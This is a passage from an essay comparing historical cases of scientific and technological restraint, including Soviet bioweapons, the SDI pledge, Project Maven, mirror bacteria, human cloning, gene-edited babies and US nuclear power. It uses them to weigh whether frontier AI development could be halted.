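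The Soviet Union's secret laboratories also did not observe the moratorium. In April 1974, three months before Berg's letter, the Soviet government set up Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation that developed biological weapons. It used recombinant DNA to try to make bacteria and viruses more useful to the military, according to the National Defense University's *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program*. The whole programme had 40 to 50 research and production facilities, according to *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (2014), testimony to the U.S. House of Representatives. The programme violated a treaty the Soviet Union had signed in 1972. A seven-month pause in the West can't have helped the Soviet programme much, but the moratorium was "universally observed" only among scientists who worked in the open.

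### Refusing military money

In 1983 President Ronald Reagan proposed the Strategic Defense Initiative, a system to shoot down Soviet nuclear missiles, partly from space. Many physicists thought it couldn't work and would speed up the arms race. In 1985 groups at Cornell and the University of Illinois began circulating a pledge not to seek or accept money from the programme. By May 1986 about 6,500 university scientists and engineers had signed, including more than half the professors in the country's 20 leading physics departments.

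Signers gave up the chance of a grant, which was a sacrifice for some, though not for those who would never have applied. Weapons laboratories and defence companies did most of the work anyway, and many university researchers still applied for the money. The government ended the programme in its original form in 1993, after the Soviet Union collapsed, without building the shield. The pledge showed Congress that many experts doubted the idea, but it's hard to say whether this mattered compared with the cost, the technical problems and the end of the Cold War.

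In 2018 more than 3,000 Google employees signed a letter asking the company to leave Project Maven, a Pentagon programme to analyse drone footage, and about a dozen resigned. In June Google said it would not renew the contract. It also published principles that ruled out building AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violated international norms. JS Tan, a tech worker and organiser who has cowritten a history of the movement, told Truthout that the publicity forced Google to give in.

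Other companies took over the work, notably Palantir, which makes data-analysis software. In 2024 Palantir won a Maven contract worth up to $480 million, while Google's had reportedly been worth $9 million. In February 2025 Google removed the ban on weapons and surveillance from its principles, and in 2026 it made its deal with the Pentagon despite new petitions. So the protest kept Google out of this work for several years, but the military still got the work done.

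The protest may also have made later ones harder. Tan says managers at first sympathised with activist employees, then got tired of being told how to run their businesses and began to retaliate. His coauthor, Clarissa Redwine, says that when Google fired employees over a protest about Palestine, it also fired bystanders.

### Mirror life

Many of the molecules in living things come in only one of two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands. A mirror bacterium would be built from the opposite forms. Immune systems recognise germs partly by the shape of their molecules, so they might miss it. The viruses and other predators that limit ordinary bacteria might also be unable to attack it. In the worst case it could spread around the world and infect people, animals and plants.

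In December 2024, 38 scientists wrote in the journal *Science* that nobody should create mirror bacteria unless new evidence showed that they would be safe, and that funders should not pay for attempts. Some of the scientists had worked towards mirror cells themselves, including Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota, who gave up that research. The group still supported work on individual mirror molecules, which might make longer-lasting drugs. Biologists disagree about how far that work should go, for example whether anyone should make a mirror version of the ribosome, the part of a cell that builds proteins.

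So far, people have had little temptation to break this agreement. Nobody knows how to build a mirror bacterium, and the 38 scientists thought it would take at least a decade to find out. No company depends on one for its revenue, and no army is known to want one. The biologists stopped when only a few people had to give up a research project, and AI development passed that stage many years ago.

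### Cloned babies, edited babies and nuclear reactors

In 1997 scientists announced the birth of Dolly the sheep, the first mammal cloned from an adult cell. She was the only lamb to survive from 277 attempts. Many countries have since banned cloning children, and in 2005 the United Nations adopted a non-binding declaration calling on its members to prohibit human cloning. The United States still has no federal ban. A few doctors and a religious sect claimed in the early 2000s to have cloned people, but none of them provided proof. In 2018 Chinese researchers announced that they had cloned monkeys, so cloning a human is probably possible. But there is little demand, because most infertile couples can use ordinary fertility treatment, and trying to clone a child would probably cause many miscarriages and birth defects.

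Heritable genome editing changes an embryo's DNA in a way the child can pass on. In 2015 the organisers of an international summit in Washington said it would be irresponsible to use the technique until it was safer and had broad public support. Three years later He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to make them resistant to HIV. A third child followed. Several foreign scientists had known of his plans and didn't stop him, and the public found out only after the twins were born. Doctors already had a reliable way to keep a father with HIV from infecting his child, so the experiment wasn't needed to protect the twins.

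A Chinese court sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison after he created gene-edited babies, and China later made such experiments a specific crime. No one is known to have copied him in the years that followed. But in 2025 American start-ups began raising money for research on editing embryos, so the ban may soon face commercial pressure for the first time.

Nuclear power in the United States is a different kind of case, because nobody decided to give it up. No reactor that American utilities began building after 1978 opened until Vogtle 3 in Georgia, in 2023. Rick Korzekwa says in AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* that safety regulation increased the cost of building a plant tenfold. At first, each doubling of nuclear capacity made new plants cheaper by a constant fraction. From about 1970, regulation and protests reduced the number of plants, so engineers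 had fewer chances to learn how to build them cheaply and safely. The high prices then discouraged further building.

Regulation was probably not the only cause. Interest rates rose sharply in the 1970s, demand for electricity grew more slowly than utilities had expected, and companies managed many of the projects badly. American utilities kept most of their existing reactors, which still produce nearly a fifth of the country's electricity.

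### How the studies choose their cases

AI Impacts and the AI governance researcher Matthijs Maas have both looked for technologies that people could have developed but didn't. AI Impacts uses the narrower definition. Its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* covers cases in which someone could have expected to gain a lot from a technology but held back because it would harm others. The researchers find candidates by brainstorming, asking people and reading, then investigate the promising ones.

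AI Impacts has investigated three valuable technologies that were held back, according to its *Incentivized technologies not pursued*. It estimates that some countries have given up $1 billion to $10 billion and 1,000 to 10,000 lives a year by holding back nuclear power. It thinks geoengineering, such as spraying particles into the upper atmosphere to reflect sunlight, could be worth $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by the middle of the century. The third is the challenge trial, in which doctors deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine. AI Impacts estimates that at least $1 trillion and 100,000 lives were lost because such trials were held back for COVID-19.

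Maas uses a broader definition, which covers almost any technology that someone delayed, abandoned or never built. He lists about 160 candidates, many of which still need investigation. Examples in Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022) include radiological weapons, nuclear-powered aircraft, a Soviet internet, French hovertrains and Edward Teller's plan for a bomb 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima. He also says that countries abandoned most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes they began or considered.

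Maas argues that people underestimate how common restraint is because they remember the dangerous weapons that governments built and mostly forget the ones they rejected. When historians notice a rejected technology, they may assume that it would never have worked. This seems right, but his own list overstates restraint by including technologies that were held back for other reasons. Hovertrains failed because of conflicts of interest among French officials. The flying shuttle, a weaving tool, took 5,000 years to appear because no one had thought of it. Electric cars lost to petrol cars partly because batteries were poor. Maas says that concern about risks, treaties or public opinion was the real reason in only "a few cases".

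Neither list shows how often restraint succeeds, because both leave out the failures, and nobody has counted the attempts. If all 160 of Maas's candidates were genuine, the success rate would be 80 percent for 200 attempts to stop a technology, but 8 percent for 2,000.

### Comparing the cases

The table sets the refusals and the restrained technologies beside frontier AI.

| Case | Community | Commercial value at the time | Substitutes | Could others see a breach? | Did law follow? | Result |
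|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Fission papers, 1939–40** | A few laboratories in America and Europe | Small; hopes of nuclear power | Sharing manuscripts privately | Yes, in print | Yes, wartime and later secrecy laws | Failed in 1939, mostly worked in America from 1940 |
| **Rotblat, 1944** | One scientist among thousands | None, but huge military value | None for the bomb | No; he had to hide his reasons | No | Project continued |
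| **Recombinant DNA, 1974–75** | Small, mostly American | Small but growing | Other experiments | In open laboratories, not secret ones | Yes, rules for funded research | Held for seven months |
| **Missile defence pledge, 1985–86** | About 6,500 at American universities | Research grants | Other grants | Mostly, from grant records | No | Programme continued |
| **Project Maven, 2018** | Thousands of staff at one company | About $9 million for Google | Other customers | Partly; some contracts are secret | No | Other companies took over |
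| **Mirror life, since 2024** | Few laboratories, several countries | Almost none | Mirror molecules | Perhaps not until too late | No specific ban | Held so far |
| **Human cloning** | Skilled laboratories and clinics in many countries | Small | Fertility treatment | Only after a birth, if then | Yes, in many countries | No confirmed birth |
| **Heritable editing** | Skilled laboratories and clinics in many countries | Small so far | Embryo screening | Only after a birth, if then | Yes, in many countries | One known breach, three children |
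| **American nuclear power** | A few manufacturers, dozens of utilities | Billions of dollars a year | Coal and gas | Yes, during construction | Yes, strict regulation | Very few new reactors |
| **Frontier AI** | Perhaps thousands of key people, mainly in America and China | Hundreds of billions of dollars a year in investment | Existing models, in part | Large training runs, but not small experiments | No ban | No general halt |

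The size of a research community seems to matter less than whether the people doing the work join the refusal. About 140 scientists at Asilomar could settle rules for their field in a few days, which would be impossible for the 25,677 authors at NeurIPS. But the missile defence pledge didn't stop the programme, even though it had more signers than the "hundreds or low thousands" of people who can improve frontier AI, by the lowest estimate. The physicists who signed weren't the ones building the weapons. An AI pledge signed by a thousand of the people who run the large experiments would have more effect than one signed by 10,000 university researchers.

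People had good substitutes in nearly every case where restraint lasted. A couple who can't have a cloned child can have a child another way, and a utility that can't afford a reactor can burn gas. Some of the countries that gave up nuclear weapons programmes could rely on American protection. Existing AI models are a partial substitute for more advanced ones and would satisfy many customers for years, but they wouldn't satisfy a company whose investors expect it to build superintelligence, or a government that fears its rival will build it.

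In most cases where restraint lasted, a law followed. In the missile defence and Maven cases, no law followed and others did the work. This supports the view that refusal is a first step towards legislation. However, legislatures can easily ban something few people want, so weak demand for cloning may explain the bans more than the bans explain the weak demand.

How easily a violation could be hidden made less difference. Cloning and genome editing are much easier to hide than a reactor, but only one scientist is known to have broken the norm against edited babies. It helped that he wanted to be famous for the experiment, so he had little to gain from keeping it secret. A company that trained a forbidden model could profit from using it secretly.

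Josh Thorsteinson, who has organised a university AI safety group, doubts that the recombinant DNA moratorium could be repeated for AI. He points out that AI researchers are far more numerous and dispersed than the biologists were, and the financial incentives are much greater. The biologists also knew they would soon return to work, whereas an AI pause might have no end date. He adds that developers ignored the 2023 open letter asking for a pause. These are strong objections, though OpenAI and Anthropic paused some of their work in 2026.

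Maas lists other features that helped hold back past technologies and are weak or absent in AI. Some technologies needed years of development before they could make money, so a government could cancel them without upsetting customers. Others belonged to a single institution, which could end them alone. AI companies sell each model while they build the next, and several are competing. Maas also lists public aversion, which was weaker for AI when he wrote in 2022 but has grown since, judging by the votes against data centres.

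Limits on AI may also have less room for failure. He Jiankui's breach harmed, at most, a few children and their descendants, so a norm that stopped everyone else still prevented most of the harm. Korzekwa notes that the nuclear waste from two plants is about twice as bad as the waste from one. If a single superintelligence could endanger the whole world, a ban as successful as the one on edited babies would not be enough.

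### Two readings of the record

People who want to halt AI see these cases as proof that technology can be stopped. *Can a technology really be stopped?*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, says humanity is good at slowing technology down and often does it too much. Its examples include American rules on medicines, housing and nuclear power, and the exams every state requires hairdressers to take. It recommends relaxing many of those rules and applying the same determination to superintelligence.

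Sceptics can reply that restraint held mainly where people lost little money and no military advantage, and the military cases support them. The United States gave up its biological weapons in 1969, when it already had a large nuclear arsenal, and at about the same time the Soviet government decided to build a large new biological weapons programme. American physicists kept quiet about fission when secrecy helped their side in a war. Rotblat, the missile defence signers and Google's staff all refused work that a government considered important to its security, and each time the work went on without them.

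The three AI Impacts cases are harder for sceptics to explain, since the losses ran to billions or even trillions of dollars. But Korzekwa's main doubt about these cases is that it's unclear who could have collected the money. Faster vaccines would have saved many lives, but Pfizer would have sold its doses anyway. Much of the benefit of replacing coal with nuclear power would have gone to people who breathed cleaner air, and they don't pay the utility for it. Sceptics could better argue that restraint held where decision-makers lost little, even if society lost a great deal. If they're right, restraint on AI looks difficult, because the companies and their employees expect to collect much of the gain themselves.

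Korzekwa's cases also suggest that a society can restrain people who do stand to gain by letting someone else decide. Regulators tend to be cautious because they get the blame if they approve something that goes wrong and little credit if it goes well. Hospital ethics boards kept challenge trials rare for this reason, despite the savings the trials might have offered drug companies. An agency that licensed frontier models would probably become cautious too, unless the companies or the president prevented it.

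Informal norms are more fragile. For decades climate scientists published little on geoengineering, although no law prohibited it. In 2006 the editor of a major climate journal broke the taboo, and the number of papers on the subject rose more than twentyfold within two years.
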